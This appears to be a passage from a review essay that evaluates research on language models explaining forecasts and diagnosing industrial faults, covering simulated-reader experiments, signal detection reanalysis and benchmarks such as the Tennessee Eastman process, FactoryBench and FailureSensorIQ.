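| The same task, with a placebo for comparison | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo 45.8%) |
| Predict the effect of changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Approve sound inputs | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Spot corrupted inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

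None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that a well-written narrative can make readers more trusting without helping them, but their results support some parts of that conclusion much better than others.

### Judging the size of an error

In the first experiment, judges predicted whether a forecast would be off by less than 5%, by 5% to 15%, by 15% to 30%, or by more. Their accuracy was 41.7% without the narrative and 39.2% with it. Most of this small drop arose because the researchers counted unreadable replies as wrong, and these were more common with the narrative (38 of 240 judgments) than without it (13 of 120). Among readable replies, accuracy was 46.7% without the narrative and 46.5% with it.

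A judge that always answered "5% to 15%" would have scored 48.3%, since 29 of the 60 weeks fell in that range, but the prompt told judges not to default to a safe middle answer. The task may have been too hard to reveal a benefit. Giving judges the SHAP values and average errors as well as the inputs raised accuracy only from 35.8% to 41.7%, which was not significant either. How far a forecast misses depends partly on what the household does that week, and the prompt did not include that information. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a halving of the odds of a right answer to an increase of about half.

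Lukassen and colleagues also report that confidence rose without any gain in accuracy. Average confidence was 3.33 with the inputs alone, 3.81 with the SHAP values and average errors added, and 3.92 with the narrative as well. Most of the rise came from the extra numbers, and the further rise with the narrative was not significant (p = .62), so this experiment gives little evidence that the narrative itself made judges more confident. Wrong answers showed the same pattern, with average confidence rising from 3.46 to 3.83 with the numbers and to 3.90 with the narrative.

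### A narrative about the wrong week

The second experiment repeated the task with a placebo, a narrative written for a different week. If a placebo raises confidence as much as the real narrative does, the reader is probably responding to the presence of an explanation rather than to its content.

Average confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. The real narrative's effect was significant (p = .002) and the placebo's was borderline (p = .051). The difference between the two narratives was not significant (p = .12), which Lukassen and colleagues take as evidence that the presence of text matters rather than its content. But a non-significant difference doesn't show that the two effects are equal, and the figures for each judge also complicate the claim.

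| Average confidence | No narrative | Real | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.62 | 3.90 | 3.71 |
| GPT-4o | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.09 |

DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose about three times as much with the real narrative as with the placebo, so the content seems to have affected its confidence. GPT-4o's confidence did not rise with the real narrative. Averaging the two judges' results hides this difference.

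Experiments with people give the placebo idea mixed support. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one in which placebo explanations raised trust in a system recommending healthy choices as much as real explanations did. In another, placebo explanations raised trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human.

The second experiment repeated two conditions from the first, with the same task, prompt and narratives, but accuracy was higher in both. It rose from 41.7% to 45.0% without a narrative and from 39.2% to 47.9% with the real narrative. All the replies were readable this time, which explains most of the larger rise. Differences of two or three points, such as the real narrative's lead over the placebo, are therefore very weak evidence of a difference between conditions.

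### Changed inputs and worked examples

In the third experiment, the researchers changed the three inputs with the largest SHAP values in each week, for example by raising or lowering the previous week's use by 25%, and ran the forecasting model again. Judges predicted whether the forecast would rise by more than 5%, fall by more than 5% or stay about the same. They were right 53.3% of the time with the SHAP values alone and 57.9% of the time when they also had the narrative (p = .27). Most of the gain came from GPT-4o, which improved from 46.7% to 54.2%.

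The narrative may also have helped judges recognise when they were right. With it, 71% of answers given with a confidence of 5 were correct, compared with 24% of those given with a confidence of 3. Without it, the figures were 56% and 41%. One of the paper's tests of this difference was significant (p = .019) and another was not (p = .095). The effect is therefore uncertain, but it does not fit the idea that narratives only inflate confidence.

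The fourth experiment tested whether narratives help judges learn from past examples. Judges studied five earlier weeks with their forecasts and actual consumption, then judged the size of the forecast error for a new week. In one condition the five examples included narratives, but the new week never had one. Accuracy was 36.4% without narratives and 40.5% with them (p = .18). DeepSeek-R1 improved from 30.9% to 40.0%, while GPT-4o fell from 41.8% to 40.9%. Consecutive tests shared four of their five examples, so the result is less reliable than one based on 330 independent judgments. Confidence averaged 3.57 in both conditions.

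In three of these four experiments, accuracy was three to five points higher with the real narrative. That difference is too small to establish a benefit, but the experiments don't rule one out either. Lukassen and colleagues counted an effect as practically zero if 95% of the estimated probability lay in a narrow band around no effect. For the real narratives, between 13% and 35% did.

### Spotting corrupted inputs

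The most worrying result comes from the fifth experiment, in which the researchers used out-of-distribution inputs. They replaced the previous week's consumption with about 51 kWh in cold weeks, a fifth below the normal minimum, and with about 328 kWh in warm weeks, a fifth above the maximum. They changed the figures for the six weeks before that in the same direction, then generated new forecasts, SHAP values and narratives. A narrative could report these numbers correctly and still mislead, because the forecast was based on made-up consumption figures.

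Judges saw sound and corrupted cases and labelled each one "reliable" or "unreliable". They caught 15% of the corrupted cases with the narrative and 30% without it. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that narratives reduce the ability to flag unreliable predictions. But judges also approved more of the sound cases with the narrative, 98.3% compared with 95.0%. Both changes would also occur if the narrative made judges more likely to answer "reliable" for every case.

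Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these two possibilities. It assumes that each case gives the judge some impression of oddness, and that the judge says "unreliable" when the impression passes a threshold. The index d′ measures how far apart the average impressions of corrupted and sound cases are, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of corrupted cases called unreliable) − z(share of sound cases called unreliable)

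The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. A rough calculation from the pooled rates gives

without the narrative: z(0.30) − z(0.05) = −0.52 + 1.64 ≈ 1.12

with the narrative: z(0.15) − z(0.017) = −1.04 + 2.13 ≈ 1.09

On these figures, the judges could tell the cases apart about equally well in both conditions, but their threshold rose from 1.64 to 2.13 standard deviations above the average sound case.

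The paper's statistics fit this account. Its significant result (p = .002) is that the narrative affected accuracy differently on sound and corrupted inputs. A general shift towards answering "reliable" is enough to cause that difference, since the answer is correct only for sound inputs. In the paper's model, the narrative roughly tripled the odds of answering "reliable" for both sound and corrupted inputs.

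The calculation is rough partly because it pools two judges that performed very differently. GPT-4o approved nearly everything, catching 5.0% of the corrupted cases without the narrative and 0.8% with it. It never rejected a sound case, so its d′ can't be calculated without an arbitrary correction. DeepSeek-R1 caught 55.0% without the narrative and 29.2% with it, with d′ of about 1.41 and 1.29 respectively. It wrongly rejected only ten sound cases across the two conditions, too few to rule out a real change in d′.

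A likely cause of the shift is advice to trust the forecast, like GPT-4o's for the week in November 2009. That advice relied on average errors measured on uncorrupted data, and the prompt included the same averages every week, even when the inputs were corrupted. Advice based on them would make any forecast look more reliable without helping a judge tell good forecasts from bad ones. Lukassen and colleagues did not test narratives without this advice.

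The researchers offer a different explanation, that the narrators rationalised the strange inputs. They had expected models with general knowledge of household electricity to detect and mention values far outside the seasonal norm. Both explanations could be true, since a narrator that had detected the problem might have changed its advice.

The shift matters to an operator even if d′ stayed the same. Suppose a utility checks 1,000 forecasts, 20 of them based on corrupted inputs. At the rates in the experiment, judges without narratives would catch 6 of the 20 and reject 49 sound forecasts. With narratives, they would catch 3 and reject about 16. Overall accuracy would rise from 93.7% to 96.7%, so the narratives would look like an improvement in a test that reported only average accuracy. But they would do more harm than good wherever missing a corrupted forecast is worse than making about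 11 needless checks, which is easy to imagine if the input comes from a failed sensor in a plant.

A changed threshold is also easier to correct than a lost ability. An operator who knows that narratives encourage approval can investigate on less evidence, or first check a separate warning about unusual inputs, as Lukassen and colleagues suggest.

### How well simulated readers match people

People usually get narratives because they struggle to read a table of SHAP values. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 can read the table even when the prompt describes them as knowing little about statistics. The narrative is generated from the table, so it adds little for a reader that already uses the numbers well. In the XAIstories survey, people were 16 points better at predicting the effect of changed inputs with a story than with a chart, while the gain for the LLM judges was under five points. The two experiments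 also differ in that the judges always had the SHAP values, while the people with stories had no chart. Still, the lack of a clear benefit for language models is weak evidence that people wouldn't benefit.

A large experiment on a different task found a wide gap between human readers and a language model standing in for them. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers whether social media posts were written by a person or by GPT-5.4. Each post came with hints from a language model, such as to look for informal emotional words. Over 21,263 decisions, people were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. When Qwen 3.6 posed as a participant and made the same number of decisions, it was right 76.4% of the time, probably because it could already recognise AI-written text.

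Shu and colleagues then measured how this gap affects readers' accuracy. They trained a small program to predict what readers would decide, and used its predictions to train Qwen 3.6 to write hints that led to right answers. One version of the program learned from human decisions and another from Qwen's simulated ones. In a randomised experiment with 693 people, which also included two other kinds of training, estimated accuracy was 63.7% with the hints based on human decisions and 55.1% with those based on simulated decisions. However, a simulation can be accurate if it learns from real readers. The program trained on human decisions predicted individual choices with 71.0% accuracy, close to the maximum of 72.9% possible without knowing who was answering.

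Simulated readers might still rank explanations correctly even if their scores are wrong. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* explains that a model ranks two explanations correctly if the errors in its average scores differ by less than the gap between the human averages. Suppose people average 64% with one explanation and 60% with another. A model that scores 15 points too high on both keeps the order, but one that scores 15 points too high on the first and 20 on the second reverses it.

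*Beyond Proxy Metrics* reports how 14 models ranked explanations in adapted versions of five studies with people. The average rank correlation with the human results was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In the task closest to Lukassen and colleagues' experiments, predicting incomes with an AI's advice, the average was 0.67. GPT-4o scored 0.50 because it swapped two adjacent conditions in a ranking of three. On a second task, with written biographies, the models did so well without help that explanations could improve their answers only slightly. The paper recommends simulated readers for comparing very different kinds of explanation. Simulations are least dependable for small differences, and Lukassen and colleagues were looking for differences of a few points between the same numbers with and without a text.

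Simulated readers are also poor at predicting how often people rely on an AI. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, used published results from a study in which people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to use it or look the answer up themselves. The best simulated reader, Mistral Small, missed the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. When the AI sounded certain about college mathematics, for instance, people relied on it 90.1% of the time and Mistral Small 43.2%. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subject areas were off by 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 points for assuming no differences. Giving models varied personalities made Phi 3.5 mini more accurate about overall rates but less accurate about differences between subject areas. Wang and Hu tested only older open-weight models, so current models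 may do better.

Language models are particularly weak at reproducing people's confidence ratings. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, had seven models repeat a study in which people used explanations to predict whether a driver was over the alcohol limit or a chemical was safe. The two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, reproduced six of the nine statistical findings. All seven did best on the findings about predictions and worst on those about confidence. Lukassen and colleagues' claims about inflated confidence are based on the same kind of rating, and their models gave a 4 most of the time. GPT-4o was also a poor substitute for people in a task outside explainable AI. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared it with 30 people and found signs of bias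 and a lack of depth in its judgments.

Lukassen and colleagues suspect that narratives would mislead people even more than they misled the judges, because fluent writing tends to sway people more. They may be right about trust, but people also have more to gain from a readable account of the numbers. The shift towards "reliable" is the result most likely to hold for people, because experiments with people have found a similar one. Marusich and colleagues' participants, for example, agreed with GPT-4o more often when they read its neutral explanations, without becoming more accurate. But a simulation that misses human reliance rates by 20 points or more can't show how large the shift would be for a plant operator. *ConSim* (2025), which also uses language models as readers, treats their results as an approximation that can justify paying for a study with people, and Lukassen and colleagues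 call such a study the necessary next step for their own findings.

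## Tests on machine faults whose cause is known

Checking a diagnosis in a working plant is hard because the true cause may be unknown until someone takes the machine apart. Researchers avoid this problem by creating faults themselves, often in a simulator, and comparing a language model's diagnosis with the known cause.

Much of this work uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. It has 41 measured variables, such as temperatures and flow rates, and 12 manipulated variables, such as valve positions. Of its 21 preset faults, 15 have known causes. Controllers adjust the valves throughout, so a fault can disturb variables far from where it began. A large change in a variable may therefore be the controllers' response rather than part of the cause.

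### From alarm to explanation in FaultExplainer

Khan and colleagues built FaultExplainer around this plant in 2024. It raises alarms with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. The program takes 500 readings from normal operation, puts every variable on the same scale and finds combinations of variables that tend to change together. It keeps enough of these combinations, called components, to cover 90% of the normal variation. For each new reading it calculates

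T² = Σ tᵢ² / λᵢ

where tᵢ is the reading's position along component i and λᵢ is that component's variance in normal operation. T² is large when the plant is far from its usual state in a direction in which it rarely moves. The alarm sounds after six readings in a row exceed a threshold that only 1% of normal readings should exceed.

The program then divides T² among the variables. Variable j contributes

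xⱼ × Σ (tᵢ / λᵢ) pⱼᵢ

where xⱼ is its scaled value and pⱼᵢ is its weight in component i. The contributions add up to T², much as SHAP values add up to a prediction minus its baseline. They also have the same limitation, since they describe what set off the alarm and not what went wrong in the plant.

The prompt lists the six variables with the largest contributions, along with their current values, normal averages and percentage changes. It also describes the plant's units, streams and variables. One version includes a list of the 15 known causes, with an instruction to name the three most likely. The language model then writes a report that gives three candidate causes and explains how each could have produced the changes.

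Four of the 15 faults never set off the alarm. GPT-4o included the right cause among its three candidates for 7 of the other 11, and o1-preview did so for 9.

### What guessing would score

Some faults are hard to tell apart using only six variables. For example, the reactor's cooling water might enter at a new steady temperature or a randomly varying one, or the cooling water valve might stick. Khan and colleagues accept any of these answers for any of these faults, which makes a correct guess more likely. The table gives the chance that three different causes picked at random from the list of 15 include an accepted one.

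| Accepted answers | Faults | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 7, 10, 13 | 20.0% |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 37.1% |
| 3 | 5, 8, 11, 12, 14 | 51.6% |

The expected score from guessing is therefore

4 × 0.200 + 2 × 0.371 + 5 × 0.516 ≈ 4.1 out of 11

Random guessing would score 7 or more about 6% of the time and 9 or more about 0.2% of the time. So o1-preview almost certainly did better than chance, and GPT-4o probably did.

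GPT-4o's score is less impressive than that suggests, because naming Faults 4, 5 and 8 for every alarm would also score 7, although choosing those three requires knowing which answers count as equivalent. GPT-4o included Fault 6, a loss of the component A feed, in its list for all 11 faults, and it gave the same three causes in the same order for Faults 1, 6 and 8. An operator would probably investigate the first cause on the list. That cause was an accepted answer for 4 faults with GPT-4o and 5 with o1-preview, compared with about 1.5 for guessing.

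In another version of the test, the prompt did not list the possible causes. Khan and colleagues judged that each model named a correct or related cause for 8 of the 11 faults. This result is hard to interpret because a vague answer can be related to many faults. For example, GPT-4o suggested a change in feed composition for 6 of the 11 faults and a control system malfunction for 4.

### Fault 10

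In Fault 10, the temperature of the feed of component C varies at random. Neither model had this cause among its three candidates. They received these six changes:

| Variable | Change from normal average |
|---|---|
| A feed load (the valve setting) | +43.90% |
| A feed rate | +43.63% |
| Stripper steam valve | +14.59% |
| Stripper steam flow | +9.93% |
| Stripper temperature | +2.45% |
| E feed rate | −2.38% |

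The stripper is a column that removes leftover reactants from the product. GPT-4o listed a loss of A feed first, although the A feed rate had risen by 44%. Its proposed explanation was that the controllers were compensating for a "perceived loss", but its answer included the caveat that this did not explain the fall in E feed.

The explanation from o1-preview was much better written. It attributed all six changes to a slow drift in the reaction kinetics, perhaps because the catalyst was wearing out. Slower reactions would use up less of the reactants, so the controllers would add more A to keep production up. Unreacted E would accumulate, so they would cut the E feed. More leftover reactants would reach the stripper, which would need more steam and become hotter. The reaction kinetics had not drifted, although the explanation contradicted no number in the prompt and each step is reasonable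 chemistry.

The number of changes a cause explained did not show whether it was the right cause. The model also explained all six changes when it correctly diagnosed Fault 7, a loss of pressure in the C supply. When Khan and colleagues simulated a drift in kinetics (Fault 13) without giving a list of possible causes, o1-preview wrongly blamed a fall in the D feed rate and again explained all six changes. The plant measures the D feed rate directly, so adding that measurement to the six would have tested the explanation.

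For Fault 10, the prompt did contain some warnings, including that it described only a single moment. A slow drift and a random variation differ in how the readings change over time, and the model was given no earlier readings. It could have inferred from the prompt alone that it had no evidence of a drift. Sending the last few hours of data would have made a better diagnosis possible.

Another clue was that half of the changes were at the stripper, where the feed containing C enters the plant. A change in that feed's temperature could therefore alter the need for steam without any change in the reactor. Khan and colleagues say that the six variables were not directly related to the true cause, which seems too generous to the model. Still, the feed's temperature doesn't obviously explain a 44% rise in A, and an honest report might have had to leave the cause open.

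The variables missing from the list were also informative. Slower reactions would probably change the reactor's pressure or the mixture leaving it. In the simulated drift, the six largest contributions came from three pressures and three concentrations, none of which appeared in the list for Fault 10. Because the list contained the top six variables, the other 47 must have contributed less to the alarm, but o1-preview's explanation did not use this information.

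The percentages may also have misled it, because they don't show how much each variable normally fluctuates. A 2% change in one variable can be more unusual than a 40% change in another. Kim's version of the Tennessee Eastman task stores each variable's standard deviation in normal runs as well as its mean, so a change can be compared with the variable's normal fluctuation.

### Raw readings and summary statistics

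If a snapshot leaves out too much, one remedy is to send the model the readings themselves. In 2025, Lee and colleagues compared raw readings with summary statistics, using a simulated air-conditioning system with nine sensors. They introduced refrigerant leaks, compressor faults and blocked filters over ten simulated days. For each hour, GPT-4.1-nano judged whether the system was behaving abnormally. It received recent data as a table of readings, as statistics such as the mean, range and trend, or as both.

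Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of faulty hours that raise an alarm. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, statistics | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, raw readings | 0.72–0.75 | 0.84–0.93 | 0.79–0.81 |
| Simple statistical rules | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

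Lee and colleagues conclude that language models work best with summary statistics. The scores do rank that way, but they support a much less flattering interpretation. The simple rules had a recall of 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.73, the same as their precision. Those three figures fit together only if the rules flagged practically every hour, and if about 73% of the hours were faulty. An alarm that never switches off would then have an F1 score of

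2 × 0.73 × 1 / (0.73 + 1) ≈ 0.84

which is also the score of GPT-4.1-nano with statistics. GPT-4o did no better. The statistics seem to have won because they led the model to raise an alarm almost every time.

One of the lowest-scoring set-ups may have been the best at telling faulty hours from normal ones. GPT-4.1-nano had an F1 score of only 0.79 when it compared raw readings with raw readings from normal operation. By a rough calculation from the published figures, it flagged 84% of faulty hours and about 76% of normal ones. That is poor detection, but when the model was given statistics, it flagged about 99% of both faulty and normal hours.

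The printed examples show the reasoning behind some of these alarms. In one normal hour, the airflow rose to 1,000, and the compressor's power and the cooling output also rose, as happens when an air conditioner starts working hard on a hot day. The model described the airflow as "substantially above the typical maximum" and suggested a faulty sensor, although its own summary listed the previous maximum as 1,000. Its input also included data from normal operation for comparison. In another example, the alarm was right and would count as a success in a score for detection alone, but the reasons given included a rise in the outdoor temperature, which no fault in the air conditioner could cause.

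Naming the fault was harder. GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.59 with a separate prompt for each type of fault and 0.58 with a single prompt, and about half of the faults it named were not present. GPT-4.1-nano scored at most 0.44. The simple rules never named a fault correctly.

Lee and colleagues also tried correcting the models by adding past predictions and the right answers to later prompts. Most became worse. During a long period without faults, their accuracy was close to zero because they kept reporting faults. GPT-4o, when given raw readings, learned to report normal operation but then missed the next fault.

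Selecting evidence seems to help more clearly when the task is to find the failed part. *Root Cause Analysis Method Based on Large Language Models with Residual Connection* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 on failures in software services. The model found the faulty component in 23.75% of cases when given logs, measurements and request records directly, and in 48.25% when a program first combined the three kinds of data in stages. Unlike an F1 score for alarms, this accuracy figure can't be raised by flagging everything.

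### Robots with planted faults

*FactoryBench* (May 2026) tests newer models on recordings from real robot arms. The robots moved objects, drove screws and inserted pegs, and in many runs the researchers introduced a fault, such as a collision or a loose gripper. A program generated almost 70,000 questions from about 15,000 recordings, at four levels: what the robot is doing, what will follow an event, what would have happened if something had gone differently, and what is wrong and how to fix it.

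Scores on the three structured levels are corrected for chance, so guessing has an expected score of 0%. Three LLM judges score diagnosis and repair by comparing each answer with the known cause and a recovery procedure, and these scores are not corrected for chance. The simple baseline uses straight-line forecasts for numerical questions and random choices for the rest.

| Model | Current state | Effect of an event | Alternative history | Diagnosis and repair |
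|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.8% | 14.6% | 45.7% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.2% | 6.9% | 27.5% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% | 4.9% | 20.6% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.3% | 5.8% | 17.1% | 17.8% |
| Simple baseline | 4.3% | −0.2% | 6.2% | not tested |

Three of these four models did worse than the baseline at what seems the easiest task, reading the robot's current state. The higher scores for alternative histories are partly an artefact, because the baseline scores 37.2% on one type of question where guessing should score zero.

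A robotics expert, who could use software tools but no language model, answered a sample of 60 questions. Before correction for chance, the expert scored 0.962 on the current state and 0.980 on the effects of events, while the best model scored 0.712 and 0.662 on the same questions. Missing information therefore doesn't explain the failures on these first two levels. On alternative histories, the expert scored only 0.625 and did no better than the best model.

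GPT-5.1's diagnoses averaged 0.67 out of 1 for misaligned pegs and for collisions with rigid objects, which cause sudden changes in force or speed. It scored zero on every case of a missing screw, an extra part or an unstable mounting, which cause no such changes. Like the models in the air-conditioning study, it also reported faults in healthy machines, and it correctly identified only 14% of the fault-free cases.

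GPT-5.1 also had to find settings that an operator had entered wrongly, such as a payload recorded as 0 kg when the robot was carrying 1.5 kg. It usually replied with eight to twelve general suggestions, such as lowering the speed. It gave a fully correct answer once in 143 attempts, and the other five models never did. A good answer requires knowledge of the manufacturer's procedures as well as an understanding of the signals, so the low scores reflect both difficulties. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best on the structured questions but fourth of six on diagnosis and repair, so the two abilities don't seem closely related.

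The researchers examined the internal activity of one of the open-weight models to find out where the information was lost. A simple classifier using this activity could detect whether there was a fault with a score of 0.83, well above chance, even where the model's own answers were worse than guessing. The classifier could barely detect the type of fault. The model's internal activity therefore contained information about whether there was a fault that was missing from its answers, but the model seems never to have identified what the fault was.

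Giving GPT-5.1 tools did not raise its overall score. A calculation program raised its score by about 20 points on the questions about the current state where it was used. A forecasting tool lowered its score by 10.5 points on questions about alternative histories, mostly because the model copied the tool's forecasts unchanged.

### Knowing which sensor matters

A model might fail because it can't read the signals or because it doesn't know what they mean. *FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tests only this knowledge, using multiple-choice questions that contain no sensor readings. One question asks which sensor is most relevant to a fault in an electric motor's rotor windings. The answers come from international engineering standards for ten kinds of machine, including pumps, turbines and transformers.

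OpenAI's o1 was the best model in June 2025, scoring 60.4% on 2,667 questions that each had one right answer. Three human experts averaged 60.2% on a smaller set, and guessing would score about 27.5%. When the researchers reworded the questions and reordered and relabelled the options, o1's score fell to 44.2% and Llama 4 Scout's fell from 54.0% to 24.1%.

Part of that fall probably reflects the format rather than a lack of knowledge. The prompt did not specify that each question had only one right answer, and o1 lost points mostly by choosing wrong options alongside the right one. This would still be a practical problem for a narrator, since operators word their questions differently.

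Damarla and Zhu (2026), in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, tried to close the gap by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on questions similar to those in the test. Its score rose from 55.4% to 88.0%, far above the experts' average, but the trained model scored only 41% to 43% on altered versions of the test questions. A search program with no generative language model, which only looked up similar training questions, scored 73.4% on the original test. Much of the apparent expertise therefore seems to come from the resemblance between the training and test questions. Damarla and Zhu did not test a frontier model, so their results don't show how well the largest current models answer questions about sensors.

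### How far newer models have closed the gap

Models from 2024 and 2026 are hard to compare on the Tennessee Eastman process because the newer test is quite different. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) put language models in charge of responding to disturbances. The models received trends, the time left before each variable reached a safety limit, controller diagnostics and forecasts, rather than the six percentage changes used in the older test. They could also try an action in a simulator before taking it. At each call, the model chose an action and one of 12 diagnosis labels.

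Claude Sonnet 5 kept the plant within its safety limits in all 39 test runs, whereas the basic controllers alone failed to do so in 15. The model also gave the right diagnosis in all 15 of those runs. Over all 39 runs, diagnostic accuracy was 85% for Claude Sonnet 5 with high reasoning effort, 82% for the same model with low effort, 77% for GLM-5.2 and 74% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The control results are strong, but the diagnostic figures are less so. A diagnosis counted as correct if the model gave it on any call during a run, and each run allowed up to 12 calls. A program that picked one of the 12 labels at random on all 12 calls would be right at least once in

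1 − (11/12)¹² ≈ 65%

of runs, and more often where two labels were acceptable. The models were not guessing at random, but the scoring rule ignores a model that changes its mind for the worse. In one run, GLM-5.2 correctly identified a disturbance in the feed composition, then switched to a feed loss that had not occurred, and its corrections shut the plant down. Under the rule, its diagnosis was correct.

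The perfect score in the 15 dangerous runs is more convincing, because a fixed set of rules with the same information diagnosed only 2 of them. However, 12 of the 15 runs involved the same reactant imbalance, and the other 3 involved a loss of feed. These correspond to Faults 1 and 6 in FaultExplainer's list, and o1-preview already had both among its three candidates in 2024. None of the runs involved Fault 10, so they don't show whether a newer model would avoid the mistake about the catalyst.

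Alhazmi's tests suggest that better inputs and more reasoning can help. In runs where the task was to bring the plant to a new product grade, Claude Sonnet 5 ignored the wrong grade in three of nine when its summary listed the target and the measurement separately. When the summary also gave the difference between them, the model corrected the grade in all nine. In another pair of runs with identical conditions, the model blamed a sticking valve at low reasoning effort and the plant shut down, while at high effort it found the true cause and kept the plant running. Alhazmi does not claim a general effect from this single pair.

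Claude Sonnet 5 and the other models still tended to intervene unnecessarily. They did so in 42 of the 60 runs where the basic controllers were sufficient on their own, though only one of these interventions shut the plant down.

Progress looks clearer where the evidence is easier to read than a table of signals. *From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence* (2026) tested models on simulated faults in computing equipment, with evidence that included notes on individual racks. Claude Opus 4.7 found the failed component and the type of cause in all 90 runs. In the runs where clues were spread over several pieces of equipment, it gave a fully correct diagnosis, including exactly the right evidence, 90% of the time, compared with 63% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 27% for GPT-OSS-120B and 10% for Llama 3.3 70B. Because the models were given the same cases, this is good evidence that stronger models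 combine clues better. It doesn't show that they can extract those clues from thousands of vibration or torque readings, as the models in *FactoryBench* failed to do. Newer models have since replaced those tested in *FactoryBench*, FaultExplainer and the air-conditioning study, so the current gap on raw signals is uncertain.

It is also unclear whether models read plots better than numbers, because none of the experiments described here gave a model the same readings in both forms. Damarla and Zhu describe StictionGPT, a 2025 system by Xue and colleagues that turns readings from a control loop into images so that a vision-language model can look for sticking valves. A plot would make it easy to tell a steady drift from random variation, which might have helped with Fault 10. But exact values are harder to read from a plot, and a plot of six averages would contain no more information than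 the averages.

### Measured quality and chosen examples

Some recent systems produce impressive explanations, but researchers have done little to measure whether those explanations are right. *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for detecting cyberattacks on industrial plants. It learns how each sensor normally behaves for each combination of valve and pump settings. GPT-5-mini turns these patterns into sentences, explains departures from them and decides unclear cases. The system's F1 scores for detection were 89% on a water-treatment plant, 58% on a water-distribution network and 73% on a test bed that includes a boiler and a turbine.

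Those scores don't measure the explanations. The evidence for the explanations comes from one attack on the water-treatment plant, in which the attacker forced an inlet valve open and a tank overflowed. GPT-5-mini named the valve and a pump as the main suspects, and the attack log confirms that it was right about the valve. This shows that the system can produce a useful explanation, but one successful case, chosen by the researchers, is almost no evidence of how often it does.

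*LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that uses vibration to judge whether a cutting tool has slight, normal or severe wear. A language model then writes a report from the classifier's result, its confidence, the five most influential inputs and their trends. A script compared every number and direction in 552 reports with the data in the prompt.

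When given all the evidence and detailed instructions, DeepSeek V4 Flash passed every check in 550 of its 552 reports, and the script could not read the other two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed in 543 and Qwen3.8-Max in 551, and most of the failures were due to timeouts. But when DeepSeek V4 Flash received only the predicted wear and the confidence, it invented influential inputs or trends in 228 of its 349 readable reports.

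Three machining engineers also rated 100 of the reports without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated how confident they would be in a decision about replacing the tool. The language model's reports scored 3.92 out of 5, compared with 2.98 for a simple template and 3.58 for a template that grouped the evidence, so most of the improvement over the simple template did not require a language model. The engineers were not told the tool's true wear, so they rated how convincing and practical the reports were, not whether the reports were correct.

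The distinction matters because the classifier could be badly wrong. Its F1 score, averaged over the three wear states, was about 98% on tools that had contributed to its training data, but 56% on a tool absent from that data. Chen and colleagues note that this did not affect their evaluation of the language model. That is true of text fidelity, but a report could pass all their checks, with accurate figures, and still wrongly explain that a worn-out tool was fit to use.

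## Experiments that place a language model above a diagnostic tool

A language model that makes the final diagnosis can correct a specialist model's mistakes or overrule its right answers. In October 2026, Kim measured how often each happens with seven language models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the Chinese models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8.

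### Three calls for each case

The main test used 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, 25 in normal operation and 25 with each of five faults. For each run, the models received a summary of 52 variables, including how far each variable's average was from normal and whether it was drifting. The prompt also explained the variables and defined the six possible answers.

Each model labelled a run from this evidence alone. It then received the same prompt a second time, and a third time with a note giving the diagnosis of a specialist model, a logistic regression (a standard statistical classifier) trained on 300 other runs.

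The repeat call is needed because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at settings meant to prevent this. If a model changes 10 of 100 right answers after receiving bad advice, but also changes 4 of 100 when given the original prompt again, the advice accounts for only about 6 of the changes. In Kim's test, when a model was right and the specialist wrong, the repeat call never produced the specialist's wrong label. The call with advice produced it 16.4% of the time, so chance variation is an unlikely explanation.

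| Source of the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 64.7% |
| Language model with the specialist's label | 77.4% |
| Specialist alone | 83.3% |
| Always picking the right source, if either was right | 92.8% |

The specialist's label raised the models' accuracy by 12.8 points, but copying the label would have raised it by another 5.9 points (95% interval 0.7 to 12.0). A study that compared the models only with and without the label would show just the gain. The last row is an upper limit for choosing between the two labels, since no real system knows in advance which one is right.

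### Missed corrections and harmful acceptances

Across the 1,050 combined answers (seven models and 150 runs), there were 295 cases where the language model alone was wrong and the specialist was right. The combined answer was still wrong in 140 of these (47%), which are called missed corrections. In another 99 cases, the language model alone was right and the specialist was wrong. The combined answer became wrong in 15 of these (15%), which are called harmful acceptances.

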